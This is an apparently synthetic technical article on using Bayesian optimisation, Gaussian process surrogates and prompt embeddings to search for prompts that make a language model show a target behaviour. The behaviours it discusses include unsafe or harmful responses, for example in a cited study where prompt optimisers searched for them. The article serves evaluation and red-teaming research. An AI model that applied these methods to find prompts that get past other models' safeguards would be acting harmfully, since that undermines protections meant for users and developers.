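# Bayesian optimisation for finding prompts that elicit a target behaviour from a language model

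## The search problem and the Bayesian optimisation loop

A language model takes a text prompt and returns a text response. A model that responds acceptably to nearly every prompt may still produce false statements or dangerous instructions on a few, and nobody can list those few by inspecting the model. Behaviour elicitation is the search for prompts that make a given model show a chosen behaviour. Bayesian optimisation is one way to run this search when each trial is slow or expensive. It fits a fast statistical model to the prompts already tried and uses that model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next prompt.

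The evaluator does not retrain the model under test, called the target model, and does not need to see its internal workings. The evaluator chooses each prompt and reads the text the model returns. The search is limited to a budget of T queries.

### Exact strings and written rubrics

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, distinguish two versions of the problem. In string elicitation, the evaluator chooses an exact response and looks for the prompt that makes the target model most likely to produce it. In rubric elicitation, the evaluator writes a criterion, and any response that meets it counts. One of their rubrics pairs the question of why veins appear blue with the popular but mistaken answer that the blood in them lacks oxygen. A second model estimates the probability that the target model's response gives that answer.

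Success is easy to verify when the target is an exact string, but few evaluators care about one particular string. A rubric is closer to what they care about, but the judge applying it can make mistakes. Trivial prompts can satisfy either kind of target. A prompt that asks the target model to repeat a sentence will often produce that sentence, and Li and colleagues found that some of the prompt-writing models they trained settled on this trick. To learn something from the search, an evaluator has to restrict which prompts count, as well as which responses.

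Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) treated this as an optimisation problem in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. They searched for pairs of prompts and responses with a stated property, such as a harmless prompt that the model continues with abuse. They named two difficulties that recur in later work. Very few pairs have the property, and because text is discrete, a prompt cannot be adjusted in arbitrarily small steps towards a better one.

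In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a behaviour as anything that a rubric can verify automatically with high accuracy. The rubric returns 1 or 0 and may be a language model or an ordinary program. In one of their cases, the target model answers correctly and then, when the user objects, replies that it made a mistake. Red-teaming, the search for harmful behaviour, is a special case of elicitation under this definition. They judge a method by its success rate and the number of queries it makes to the target model.

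Their results also show why evaluators search for prompts instead of reusing a list of known bad ones. One such list was published in February 2024, and models released within a year of its publication almost never failed on it. Methods that adapted their prompts to the model being tested still found failures in the newer models.

### The behaviour score

An optimiser needs a number to maximise. The behaviour score says how strongly a response shows the behaviour, and the judge is whatever assigns it: a classifier, a language model following a rubric, or a person. Since the same prompt can earn different scores on different occasions, the search aims at the average. Write v(x) for the expected behaviour score of prompt x. A single query then returns

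s(x) = v(x) + ε,

where ε is noise with mean zero, and the goal is the prompt with the largest v(x). Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization*, state prompt selection in this form.

If each response is scored 0 or 1, v(x) is the probability that one response to x shows the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues call this the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They found that many prompts have an elicitation probability above zero but below 0.01, including prompts that the target model refuses on most attempts. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is harmless.

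A response can be scored by a classifier trained on labelled examples, which might return the probability that the response is abusive, or by a rubric judge, which returns a verdict or a grade. A score can also be computed without a response, from the probabilities that the target model assigns to text. It can be the log probability of a given string, or the difference between two log probabilities, such as that of "yes" minus that of "no". This difference is positive when the model assigns "yes" the higher probability, and its size shows by how much.

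Jones and colleagues compared three scores for dangerous chemical instructions. The probability of one fixed harmful answer takes a single pass through the model to compute, but the model may give the same help in other words. The probability of a telltale keyword, given the words before it, takes as little compute and tends to be higher, but it corresponds to a real attack only if the attacker can write the start of the model's response. Sampling many responses and counting those that contain the keyword comes closest to the quantity of interest, but it requires many queries. The first two scores can't be computed when the target model returns only text.

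### Where the noise comes from

Zhang and colleagues name two sources of noise. One is decoding. A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt yields different responses. The other arises when the candidate prompt is a wrapper, a set of instructions that the evaluator combines with a test request. Each query draws one of several requests, and some are easier than others.

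Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them with a standard identity. If q is the test request,

total variance = variance over q of the average score on q + average over q of the variance on q.

Repeating the same request shrinks the second term but not the first. Trying a wrapper fifty times on one request shows how well it works on that request, but reveals almost nothing about the others. Wang also recommends comparing two models on the same questions, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other and the shared difficulty cancels out. Comparing two prompts on the same requests should help in the same way.

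Even averaging out decoding noise alone takes many queries. If two prompts have elicitation probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 and each response is scored 0 or 1, each prompt needs about 150 queries for the difference between their observed averages to equal two standard errors. Running that many queries for each of thousands of candidates is impractical, so a practical search has to use the scores of one prompt to help estimate the elicitation probability of another.

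Judge error behaves differently. Part of it is random, and repetition averages that part away. The rest is systematic and sits inside v(x) itself. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation for a judge that answers yes or no. Let θ be the true rate of the behaviour, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (how often it says yes when the behaviour is present) and q₀ its specificity (how often it says no when the behaviour is absent). The rate that the judge reports is

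θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀).

For rare behaviours the second term dominates. Suppose the true rate is 0.8% and a respectable judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The judge would flag 5.7% of responses, and about seven in eight of those would be false positives. More queries would reduce the variance of this estimate but not its bias.

A search needs only to rank prompts, so judge errors do not necessarily spoil it. The same expression equals (1 − q₀) + J·θ, where J = q₀ + q₁ − 1. If the judge errs at the same rates on every prompt and J is positive, the ranking stays the same, though the differences between prompts shrink by the factor J. If the error rates vary between prompts, the ranking can change. In Fiedler's tests one judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 on biology answers from one model and only 0.18 on answers to the same questions from another. If specificity also varies from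 prompt to prompt, as seems likely, a search that maximises the judge's score will favour prompts whose responses the judge wrongly marks as showing the target behaviour.

A better judge reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict in 32% of cases when two answers swapped positions, against 12 to 15% for stronger judges from MiniMax. A majority vote among copies of one judge does not reliably fix this, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. With some human-labelled responses, an evaluator can also correct the reported rate by solving Fiedler's relation for θ, but the correction divides by J and so magnifies every other error when J is small. The simplest safeguard for a search is to have a person read the responses that produced the highest scores.

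### What blind sampling costs

The obvious alternative to a guided search is to test prompts at random. Suppose that 0.8% of the prompts in a large collection always elicit the behaviour, the rest never do, and the judge makes no mistakes. Each random query succeeds with probability 0.008, so the evaluator needs 1/0.008 = 125 queries on average to find one successful prompt.

The average hides the chance of finding nothing. Jones and colleagues write the probability of at least one hit in n queries as

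1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of the i-th prompt. With independent random draws each factor averages 0.992, and 0.992 to the power 100 is about 0.45. An evaluator who spends 100 queries therefore has a 45% chance of missing the behaviour altogether and perhaps reporting that the target model does not show it. Bringing that risk below 5% takes 373 queries.

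These figures depend only on the average of v(x) over the collection, so they would be the same for a target model that showed the behaviour on 1% of attempts for 80% of prompts. A guided search could improve little with that model, because no prompt would do better than 1%. It has more to find in the original case, where some prompts work every time, and if those prompts resemble one another, finding one helps to find the next.

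A rate of 0.8% is not especially rare either. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. They measure elicitation probabilities on a small random sample of prompts and extrapolate to predict the highest probability in a larger sample. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to release a model, but they don't identify the prompts that cause the failure. An evaluator who needs to see the failure, or to give developers something to fix, still has to search for those prompts.

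### The loop

Bayesian optimisation replaces most of the random draws with choices informed by earlier results. It uses a surrogate model and an acquisition function. The surrogate model is a statistical model that predicts the behaviour scores of untried prompts and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar scores. The acquisition function combines the prediction and uncertainty for each prompt into one number. The search chooses from a finite list of N prompts, called the candidate set, and proceeds as follows.

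1. Query the target model with a few initial prompts and have the judge score the responses.
2. Fit the surrogate model to those prompts and scores. For every candidate it now gives a posterior mean, its prediction in the light of the scores so far, and a posterior standard deviation, the spread of its uncertainty.
3. Compute the acquisition function for the candidates.
4. Query the target model with the candidate that has the highest value, and score the response.
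5. Add the new score to the data and update the surrogate model.
6. Return to step 3 until the search has spent T queries, then report the best prompt.

Only steps 1 and 4 use the target model; the other steps run on the evaluator's own machine. Sabbatella, Ponti and colleagues (2023) note in *A Bayesian approach for prompt optimization in pretrained language models* that this local computation is heavy compared with that of other black-box methods, but worthwhile when each evaluation is resource-intensive.

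Step 4 involves a trade-off between exploitation and exploration. Suppose the surrogate model predicts a score of 0.40 for prompt A, give or take 0.05, and 0.30 for prompt B, give or take 0.20. Exploitation means querying A because it has the higher predicted score. Exploration means querying B because its score is more uncertain. A will probably score close to 0.40, but B might well score 0.50 or more, and even a poor result would inform the surrogate model's predictions for similar prompts. A search that only exploits tends to keep querying prompts close to the first moderately good one it finds, while a search that only explores uses its query budget on regions where prompts don't elicit the behaviour. Acquisition functions balance the two in different ways. The upper confidence bound, for example, adds a multiple of the posterior standard deviation to the posterior mean.

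Published versions of the loop differ in how they start. Sabbatella and colleagues begin with random prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest beginning with hand-picked examples, of which they had twenty per task, and query each several times to estimate how noisy its score is. They count these warm-up queries against the budget, which is necessary for a fair comparison with random sampling. Twenty prompts with five repeats each would use 100 queries before the first informed choice.

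When the search ends, Zhang and colleagues return the prompt with the highest average observed score. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, allows either the best observed score or the highest posterior mean. If each query scores 0 or 1, choosing the highest average favours a prompt that succeeded on its only query over one that succeeded 18 times out of 20. The theory behind this rule assumes that the number of queries per prompt grows without limit, which is impossible on a small budget. An evaluator who wants to state how reliably the winning prompt works should run new queries on it after the search.

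If the only question is whether the target model can show the behaviour, one confirmed response answers it, and the search can stop.

### From better prompts to worse behaviour

Bayesian optimisation is much older than language models. Garnett (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization*, traces it to a 1962 paper by Harold Kushner. Frazier credits Žilinskas and Močkus with further early work in the 1970s, and a 1998 paper by Jones and colleagues with making it popular. Machine-learning researchers began using it widely after 2012, when Snoek and colleagues showed that it could tune the settings of neural networks, which are slow and costly to train.

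Most of the technical work on applying Bayesian optimisation to prompts had a benign purpose. Zhang and colleagues wanted prompts that make a model better at tasks such as detecting anomalies in business data, and Sabbatella and colleagues wanted prompts that make it classify text more accurately. Using their methods to elicit misbehaviour rests on an inference. The loop does not depend on what the score measures, so replacing the task score with a behaviour score should not require changes to the rest of the method.

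*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) directly supports the general idea. It describes an experiment that used optimisers from DSPy, a software framework for improving prompts, to search for prompts that produce unsafe responses. The optimisers' objective was a danger score between 0 and 1 from a judge model.

According to Frazier, Bayesian optimisation suits problems with a continuous objective, inputs with no more than about twenty numerical dimensions, and a budget of typically a few hundred evaluations. The budget matches an evaluator's situation. Raw text meets neither of the other two conditions, whichever score is used, so any search over prompts must first convert them into low-dimensional vectors.

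Rare behaviours are harder to search for than prompts for useful tasks. A prompt for a useful task usually gets a partial score, so the surrogate model can learn from differences between prompts early on. A rare behaviour scored 0 or 1 provides almost no such information. At a rate of 0.8%, twenty random initial queries all return zero 85% of the time, and the surrogate model then can't distinguish one region of the candidate set from another. Noise estimates also become unreliable, because five zeros in a row have a sample variance of zero. A surrogate model that used this variance directly would treat the prompt as certainly harmless, but a prompt with an elicitation probability of 10% gives five zeros 59% of the time. A graded score eases both problems if it rises before the behaviour fully appears, because a response that scores 0.2 where others score 0.02 already indicates a promising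 region to search.

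## Building a set of candidate prompts and representing them as vectors

A surrogate model predicts the score of an untried prompt from the scores of similar prompts, so it needs a measure of similarity. Comparing the prompts' words works badly. "Why do veins look blue?" and "What gives blood vessels their bluish colour?" share almost no words but mean nearly the same thing, while adding "not" to a long instruction barely changes the text but can reverse its meaning. The usual solution is to represent each prompt as a vector and measure similarity by the distance between vectors.

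The distance then determines how much the score of one prompt reveals about another. A common choice, which Zhang and colleagues give as their example for Gaussian processes, sets the correlation between the expected scores of two prompts at

exp(−d²/ℓ²),

where d is the distance between their representations and ℓ is a length scale. Suppose one prompt scores 0.40 above average and the score has no noise. The surrogate model then predicts 0.31 above average for a prompt at distance ℓ/2, but less than 0.01 above average for a prompt at distance 2ℓ.

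The search also has to convert vectors back to text, because the target model accepts only text. If the candidates form a finite list, the evaluator can store each prompt next to its vector. If the optimiser can choose any point in the space, the search needs a way to generate a prompt for that point. Published methods differ mainly in how they convert vectors back to text.

### Expanding twenty examples into a candidate set

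Zhang and colleagues expand a set of twenty example prompts that they picked by hand from online sources. An elicitation search could start from twenty hand-written attempts to produce the behaviour. A text autoencoder turns the examples into vectors. It has two neural networks, an encoder that compresses a text into a fixed-length vector and a decoder that is trained to reconstruct the text from that vector. Zhang and colleagues take a pretrained autoencoder and train both networks further on the example prompts. They then freeze the decoder and remove its randomness, so a given vector always yields the same prompt. Each vector has 3,584 entries between −1 and 1.

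The candidate set then grows by one prompt at a time.

1. Compute the sample covariance matrix of the vectors collected so far. It records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together.
2. Pick one of these vectors at random as the parent. Each earlier use as a parent divides a vector's chance by about 2.7, which spreads the choice over the whole set.
3. Add Gaussian noise with that covariance to the parent. The noise moves it mostly in directions in which the existing prompts already differ.
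4. Decode the new vector into text.
5. Keep the result if every entry lies between −1 and 1 and if the new text is neither too close to the parent's text nor too far from it. The measure is cosine similarity, and the limits are the 10% and 90% quantiles of the similarities between pairs of original examples. Twenty examples give 190 such pairs.
6. Repeat until the set contains N prompts.

The lower limit removes texts that have little to do with the parent, and the upper limit removes near-copies. Some filter is necessary because, at the start, the noise typically places a new vector about 0.7 times as far from its parent as two examples are from each other. None of these steps queries the target model, so the expansion uses none of the budget.

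Vectors with 3,584 entries are too long for a surrogate model fitted to perhaps a few hundred scores. Zhang and colleagues shorten them by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the candidates vary most and describes each candidate by its position along the first few. In their tests on short language tasks, they kept 50 directions. The shortened vector is z = AX, where X is the original vector and A is a matrix with one row for each direction kept. The method stores X alongside z and decodes X to query a candidate, so it never has to reverse the projection.

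### What the construction loses

Principal component analysis gives the most weight to the directions in which candidates vary most. It does not use the scores, so those directions may not affect the target model's behaviour. Suppose the candidates differ mainly in length and politeness, but the target model errs only when a prompt states a false premise. Two prompts that differ only in the premise will then have similar representations, and the surrogate model will wrongly predict similar scores. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional later step that refits the projection to the observed scores.

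With only twenty examples, however, the main restriction comes before the projection. Twenty points span at most 19 dimensions, and adding noise with their covariance stays within that span, even if the covariance is recomputed from the new points. All the candidates therefore lie in a subspace of at most 19 dimensions, which 50 principal components capture completely. This helps the surrogate model, since 19 dimensions is within Frazier's limit, but it also means the search can move only in directions along which the examples differ. If none of the examples uses a fictional setting, for instance, the expansion is unlikely to produce one.

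Zhang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their procedure eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point in the original space. The proof assumes noise in all 3,584 directions, which a sample covariance matrix can provide only if it is computed from at least 3,585 examples. They leave the choice of examples to future work.

Decoded prompts can also be ungrammatical, because the filter checks similarity, not grammar. One prompt selected for comparing two answers begins "Exam the reasoning strength and detail coverage", and others repeat words or trail off. A garbled prompt that elicits a behaviour still proves that the target model can show it. But it is weaker evidence that ordinary users will encounter the behaviour, and developers may find it harder to identify the cause.

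### Fixed pools

An evaluator can avoid decoding vectors into text by choosing from an existing pool of prompts, as red-teaming searches often do. A sentence encoder, a network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, converts each prompt into a vector. *Manifold of Failure* (2026), which maps the prompts that lead models to harmful responses, uses the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. Human-written prompts are readable, and the evaluator can encode the whole pool before the first query.

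The representation can also reflect how the prompts were put together. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026) describes HbBoPs, which chooses among ready-made prompts using a Gaussian process that models the instruction and the worked examples as separate components. An elicitation search could likewise model a wrapper and the request inside it separately, so that a score for one combination informs predictions for others with the same wrapper or request.

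Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding by Elicitation*, give three reasons not to rely on general-purpose text embeddings. First, the embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a surrogate model fitted to a few observations in such a space learns almost nothing. Second, principal component analysis would reduce the dimensions, but it would keep the features that matter most in text generally, which may not be those that affect the score. Third, turning an arbitrary vector back into text requires a trained decoder. Only the first two objections apply to a fixed pool of prompts, where every vector already has its text, but the search can never find a prompt outside the pool.

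### Soft prompts

An earlier method let the optimiser create new prompts by steering a second language model. In *InstructZero*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched over soft prompts. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that an open model receives in place of the vectors for ordinary words, and it need not correspond to any words. In Vicuna 13B, the open model they used, each vector has 5,120 numbers (*Use Your INSTINCT*, 2023), so a soft prompt of five vectors has 25,600 dimensions.

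Chen and colleagues searched a 10-dimensional space instead and multiplied each point by a fixed random matrix to obtain a full-length soft prompt. Such random projections roughly preserve relative distances. Vicuna received the soft prompt and five solved examples of the task, and wrote an instruction in ordinary English. ChatGPT then followed the instruction on 20 validation examples, and its accuracy was the score. The method beat two alternatives on all 32 tasks. The first was APE, in which ChatGPT itself proposed the instructions. The second used the same two models but drew the same number of soft prompts at random. The second comparison is more informative because only the way of choosing points differed.

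Distances between soft prompts can be misleading. Many different soft prompts produce the same text, so two distant vectors may represent one prompt. *PRESTO* (2025) drew 10,000 soft prompts at random. With Mistral 7B as the open model, about half of the resulting instructions were duplicates, and with Qwen2.5 7B fewer than 3,000 were distinct. A search that does not check for duplicates will therefore use queries on text it has already tested.

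Chen and colleagues partly corrected for this by changing how the surrogate model measures similarity. For two soft prompts already tried, they compared ChatGPT's answers under the two resulting instructions. Let S be the matrix of these agreements, L the matrix of ordinary similarities between the tried vectors, and c(p) the list of ordinary similarities between a soft prompt p and each tried one. The corrected similarity is

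k(p, p′) = c(p)ᵀ L⁻¹ S L⁻¹ c(p′).

For pairs of soft prompts already tried, this equals the agreement recorded in S. For new soft prompts, it extrapolates from nearby ones that have been tried, so it cannot be used to tell in advance that a new soft prompt will produce an instruction already seen.

More recent work trains the space of codes instead of projecting it at random. *BOReFT* (2026) uses Bayesian optimisation to search a learned code space and a language model to decode each chosen code into a sequence. Decoding is random, so one code can yield different sequences with different scores, a source of noise that Zhang and colleagues avoid by using a deterministic decoder.

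### Rewriting seed prompts

Language models can also write new candidates. Ballew, Wang and Ren (2025), in *LLM Based Bayesian Optimization for Prompt Search*, start each round with the three best prompts so far. A language model reads the items answered incorrectly with each prompt, writes four criticisms, edits the prompt to address each one and paraphrases each edited version twice. Removing duplicates leaves about three new candidates for each starting prompt. They read like normal instructions. One search began with a request to use a statement's context and other information to judge whether it was a lie. By the fifth round, the prompt also mentioned the source's credibility and bias, and accuracy had risen from 47% to 57%.

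Ballew and colleagues represent each candidate prompt as a list of zeros and ones recording the target model's answers to the same 75 control items. The squared distance between two prompts is then the number of items on which their answers differ. With the setting they report, the correlation between two prompts that differ on m items is exp(−m/2). This is 0.61 for one differing answer and 0.007 for ten, so two prompts that agree on 65 of the 75 items are practically uncorrelated in the surrogate model.

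This representation reflects what a prompt does instead of how it is worded, but it requires 675 answers from the target model before the surrogate model can compare nine candidates. Testing the chosen candidate takes only 50. Ballew and colleagues count one evaluation per round when they discuss efficiency, which leaves out the answers needed to represent the candidates.

The representation would also work poorly for rare behaviours. If the list recorded whether each response showed the behaviour, all 75 entries would be zero 55% of the time for a prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.8%. Most weak prompts would then have identical vectors.

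The method performed about as well as ProTeGi, an earlier method that uses the same kind of criticism and rewriting without a surrogate model. On LIAR, a set of political statements to classify as true or false, its peak accuracy was 58.5% against 60.0% for ProTeGi. On ETHOS, a set of comments to classify as hate speech or not, it reached 95.75% against 94.5%. These are averages over three runs, and the accuracy of one unchanged prompt varied by 5 to 10% between evaluations, so neither difference is good evidence that either method is better.

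### Features named by a language model

Lin and colleagues' method, ReElicit, uses a language model both to define the representation and to write the prompts. They designed it for system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), for cases where the only feedback is one overall score for each prompt. The search starts with five scored prompts and proceeds in rounds.

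At the start of a round, a helper model reads the task description and the prompts with their scores, and proposes a few features that might explain the differences in score. Each feature has a name and a description of what the values 0 and 1 mean. The helper makes five such proposals, and for each one it rates every prompt on every feature without seeing the scores, so that it cannot simply give high ratings to prompts that did well. The method fits a Gaussian process to each set of ratings and keeps the set that best predicts scores held out from the fit. This comparison also includes the previous round's features.

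Bayesian optimisation then selects five points in the feature space. A point might be 0.85 on one feature and 0.30 on another. The helper drafts five prompts for each point, rates them and keeps the closest. It then edits that prompt up to five times, starting with the feature furthest from its target value, and stops early once the prompt is within 0.1 of the point. The target model is tested with the five finished prompts, and the next round begins.

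The representations usually have only two or three features. In a task that asks which of two statements is sarcastic, the two features from the first round measured how explicitly the prompt lists cues for sarcasm and how much it stresses the speaker's intent. By the fifth round there were three features, including whether the prompt avoids asking for too much context. The mean squared error of the held-out predictions fell from 0.061 to 0.012. The ratings were also consistent. When the helper rated prompts three times on the same features, fewer than 4% of the values had a standard deviation above 0.05.

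Lin and colleagues tested ReElicit on ten benchmark tasks with 30 repetitions each, using Llama 3.3 70B as the helper and Llama 3.1 8B as the target model. Each search evaluated 30 prompts on 250 or 500 questions each, so it used between 7,500 and 15,000 target-model queries. An evaluator limited to a few hundred queries would have to derive features from much noisier scores.

ReElicit had the highest average score on four tasks, tied for the highest on a fifth, and was not significantly worse than the best method on the others. It matched or beat each of four other methods in 78% to 85% of paired comparisons. Most margins were small. Averaged over the ten tasks, its final accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 57.3% for a version of APE that asked the helper for varied prompts without using earlier scores.

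When Lin and colleagues chose points in the same feature space at random instead of with Bayesian optimisation, final accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, about half of the full method's lead over APE. Skipping the edits that bring a prompt closer to its target point lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Keeping the first round's features throughout lowered it by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

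All ten tasks measured accuracy, so ReElicit's value for eliciting misbehaviour is untested. If its features also worked for that purpose, they would be useful to an evaluator. For example, developers would learn more from finding that failures increase with how confidently the prompt asserts a false premise than from a position along a principal component. But if the first prompts all score zero, the helper can only guess which features matter.

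### Nearby vectors must have similar scores

Every method in this section relies on the same condition: prompts with nearby vectors must have similar expected behaviour scores. A strict version requires a constant C such that, for any two prompts x and x′ with representations z and z′,

|v(x) − v(x′)| ≤ C · ‖z − z′‖.

If the candidate set is finite and its vectors all differ, some C always satisfies this, so the condition is useful only if C is small. In practice, the scores of close neighbours should differ much less than those of prompts picked at random. If two prompts share a vector but have different expected scores, no surrogate model can predict both correctly. Zhang and colleagues accept that we cannot readily assume this kind of smoothness for text.

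Lin and colleagues calculate what an imperfect representation costs. They assume that an ideal representation exists in which the score varies smoothly, and that the one in use misplaces each prompt by at most η. A prompt within δ of the best according to the approximate model is then within

δ + 2BLη

of the true best, where B limits how complicated the score function is and L limits how quickly the model's internal features change with distance. Misplacement therefore does more damage when scores change steeply. Lin and colleagues expect scores averaged over many interactions to change gradually as a prompt's meaning changes. The probability of a forbidden response may change more abruptly, because a small edit can decide whether the target model refuses.

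An evaluator can use prompts already scored to check whether prompts with similar vectors get similar scores. *SAGE* (2026) does this for task prompts by embedding them in 3,072 dimensions, grouping pairs by distance and estimating how accuracy varies with distance. It warns that the usual correlation estimate can be misleading when prompts form clusters with different average scores. If scores differ as much between the closest prompts as between distant ones, the surrogate model can't use the representation to predict scores.

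Small changes in wording sometimes have large effects. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) calls this the sharpness of the prompt landscape and reports that a slight paraphrase can make a prompt fail dramatically. In work by Ballew and colleagues, the language model that rewrote prompts sometimes reversed the labels, so that the new prompt asked for "True" when a statement was false. The two versions can differ by a single word, and a sentence encoder is likely to place them close together. But if the original prompt has 95% accuracy and the target model follows both versions equally well, the reversed prompt has 5%.

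On LIAR the reversal was harder to notice. If a prompt has 57% accuracy, its reversed version has 43%, and on 50 test items each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. Some reversed prompts therefore scored well by chance and became seeds for later rounds. Ballew and colleagues did not see this on ETHOS, where accuracy was far from 50%. Their own representation separates such a pair, since the target model's answers under the two prompts are opposite on all 75 control items, but it requires running the target model on those items first.

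## Surrogate models that predict untried prompts

A surrogate model starts with a predicted score for every candidate prompt. Each observed score then shifts the prediction for the tested prompt and, by a smaller amount, the predictions for prompts with nearby representations.

### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process treats the unknown expected scores of all prompts as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. Before the first query, the evaluator chooses a prior mean m, which is the score to expect from a prompt in the absence of data, and a kernel k(z, z′), which is the prior covariance between the scores of two prompts with representations z and z′. The prior variance of a single prompt is k(z, z). After t queries, the posterior mean and variance for a prompt with representation z are

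μ(z) = m + k(z)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (s − m)

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(z).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the list of the t observed scores, and s − m subtracts the prior mean from each of them.
- k(z) is the list of prior covariances between this prompt and each of the t tried prompts.
- K is the t × t matrix of prior covariances among the tried prompts.
- τ² is the noise variance of a single score, and I is the identity matrix, so τ²I adds the noise to the diagonal of K.

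The posterior mean is therefore the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed scores and the prior mean. Tried prompts that resemble z get more weight. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap, so two nearly identical tried prompts don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

With only one observed score, the matrices are single numbers. Suppose the prior mean is 0.2, the prior variance is 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2) and the noise variance is 0.01. The first query returns 0.7, which is 0.5 above the prior mean. K + τ² is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

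The tried prompt has a covariance of 0.04 with itself, so its posterior mean is 0.2 + (0.04/0.05) × 0.5 = 0.60. This is below the observed 0.7 because some of the 0.5 difference from the prior mean is probably noise. Its variance falls to 0.04 − 0.04²/0.05 = 0.008. A second prompt, whose score has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, has a covariance of 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 with it. The second prompt's mean rises to 0.2 + (0.032/0.05) × 0.5 = 0.52, and its variance falls to 0.04 − 0.032²/0.05 ≈ 0.0195. An unrelated prompt has a covariance of zero with the first, so its mean and variance stay the same.

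| Prompt | Correlation with the tried prompt | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried | 1 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Similar | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The observed scores do not appear in the variance formula, so a score of 0.1 would have left the same three standard deviations as the score of 0.7. An evaluator can therefore calculate, before making a query, how much it will reduce uncertainty. However, even a very surprising score does not raise the model's uncertainty unless the evaluator refits the kernel.

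Repeatedly querying one prompt can reduce uncertainty about other prompts only so far. If the evaluator queried the first prompt indefinitely, the standard deviation for that prompt would shrink to zero, but the standard deviation for the similar prompt would fall only from 0.14 to 0.12. The remaining uncertainty is about the difference between the two prompts, which more queries to the first cannot resolve.

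A noise variance of 0.01 suits a graded score or an average over several responses. A single response scored 0 or 1 is much noisier. If the behaviour occurs 20% of the time, the noise variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. One success would then raise the tried prompt's mean from 0.2 to only 0.36, and one failure would lower it to 0.16. Averaging 16 responses would reduce the noise variance to 0.01.

### Kernels and length scales

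Under the kernel introduced earlier, in which correlation falls with distance as exp(−d²/ℓ²), two prompts have a correlation of 0.8 when they are 0.47 length scales apart. Doubling the length scale ℓ raises the correlation at that distance to 0.95. With the same data, the similar prompt in the example would then have a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Halving ℓ instead lowers the correlation to 0.41, which gives a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.19. If ℓ is too long, the surrogate makes confident predictions about prompts unlike any that the evaluator has tried. The surrogate learns about each prompt separately if ℓ is too short, and the search does little better than random sampling.

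The usual way to choose ℓ is to maximise the log marginal likelihood, which measures how probable the observed scores were under a given kernel. Apart from a constant, it equals

−½ log |K + τ²I| − ½ (s − m)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (s − m),

where the bars denote the determinant. The second term rewards a kernel that fits the scores. The first penalises a kernel so flexible that it could have fitted almost any scores.

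This procedure can fail badly for rare behaviours. Suppose the prior mean is zero and the first twenty scores are all zero. The second term vanishes, and the first is largest when every prompt is perfectly correlated with every other. The fit therefore pushes ℓ towards infinity, and the surrogate predicts with almost no uncertainty that the untried candidates score zero too. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing ℓ, or at least capping it, until some scores differ.

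Agarwal, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for Optimal Solutions with LLMs via Bayesian Optimization*, set their kernel by hand, plotting the surrogate's fit to known solutions of one sample problem and adjusting the settings until the fit looked right. They used a Matérn kernel, a common alternative that allows the score to vary less smoothly. Their method picks a point in a space of text embeddings, then gives a language model earlier attempts that lie near that point and has it write new text.

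The method beat its competitors at guessing hidden words and designing molecules, but at writing programs to solve small puzzles it lost to a simpler method that showed the language model its best attempts so far. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings, which could not distinguish programs that differed by a few characters. Changing the kernel would not have helped, because a kernel depends only on the embeddings.

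### Computing cost

Inverting a t × t matrix takes a number of operations proportional to t³, so doubling the number of scores multiplies the work by eight. This rarely matters here, though it has given Gaussian processes a reputation for being impractical. With 500 scores, t³ is 125 million, which an ordinary computer handles in a fraction of a second. An evaluator can also average repeated scores of the same prompt and divide the noise variance by the number of repeats, so that t counts only distinct prompts.

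Computation becomes slow when the surrogate is fitted to tens of thousands of earlier evaluations. One remedy is a linear kernel, k(z, z′) = zᵀz′. The calculation then uses a matrix with one row and column for each entry of z, regardless of the number of scores, and adding a score requires a quick update instead of a new inversion.

### Estimating the noise variance

The formulas treat the noise variance as known, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate it, and it may differ between prompts. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues query five of their original example prompts three times each and compute the sample variance of each prompt's scores. They then fit a Gaussian process to the logarithms of the five variances, use it to predict a log variance for every candidate, and take the exponential of each prediction to get a positive variance. They treat these estimates as exact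 from then on.

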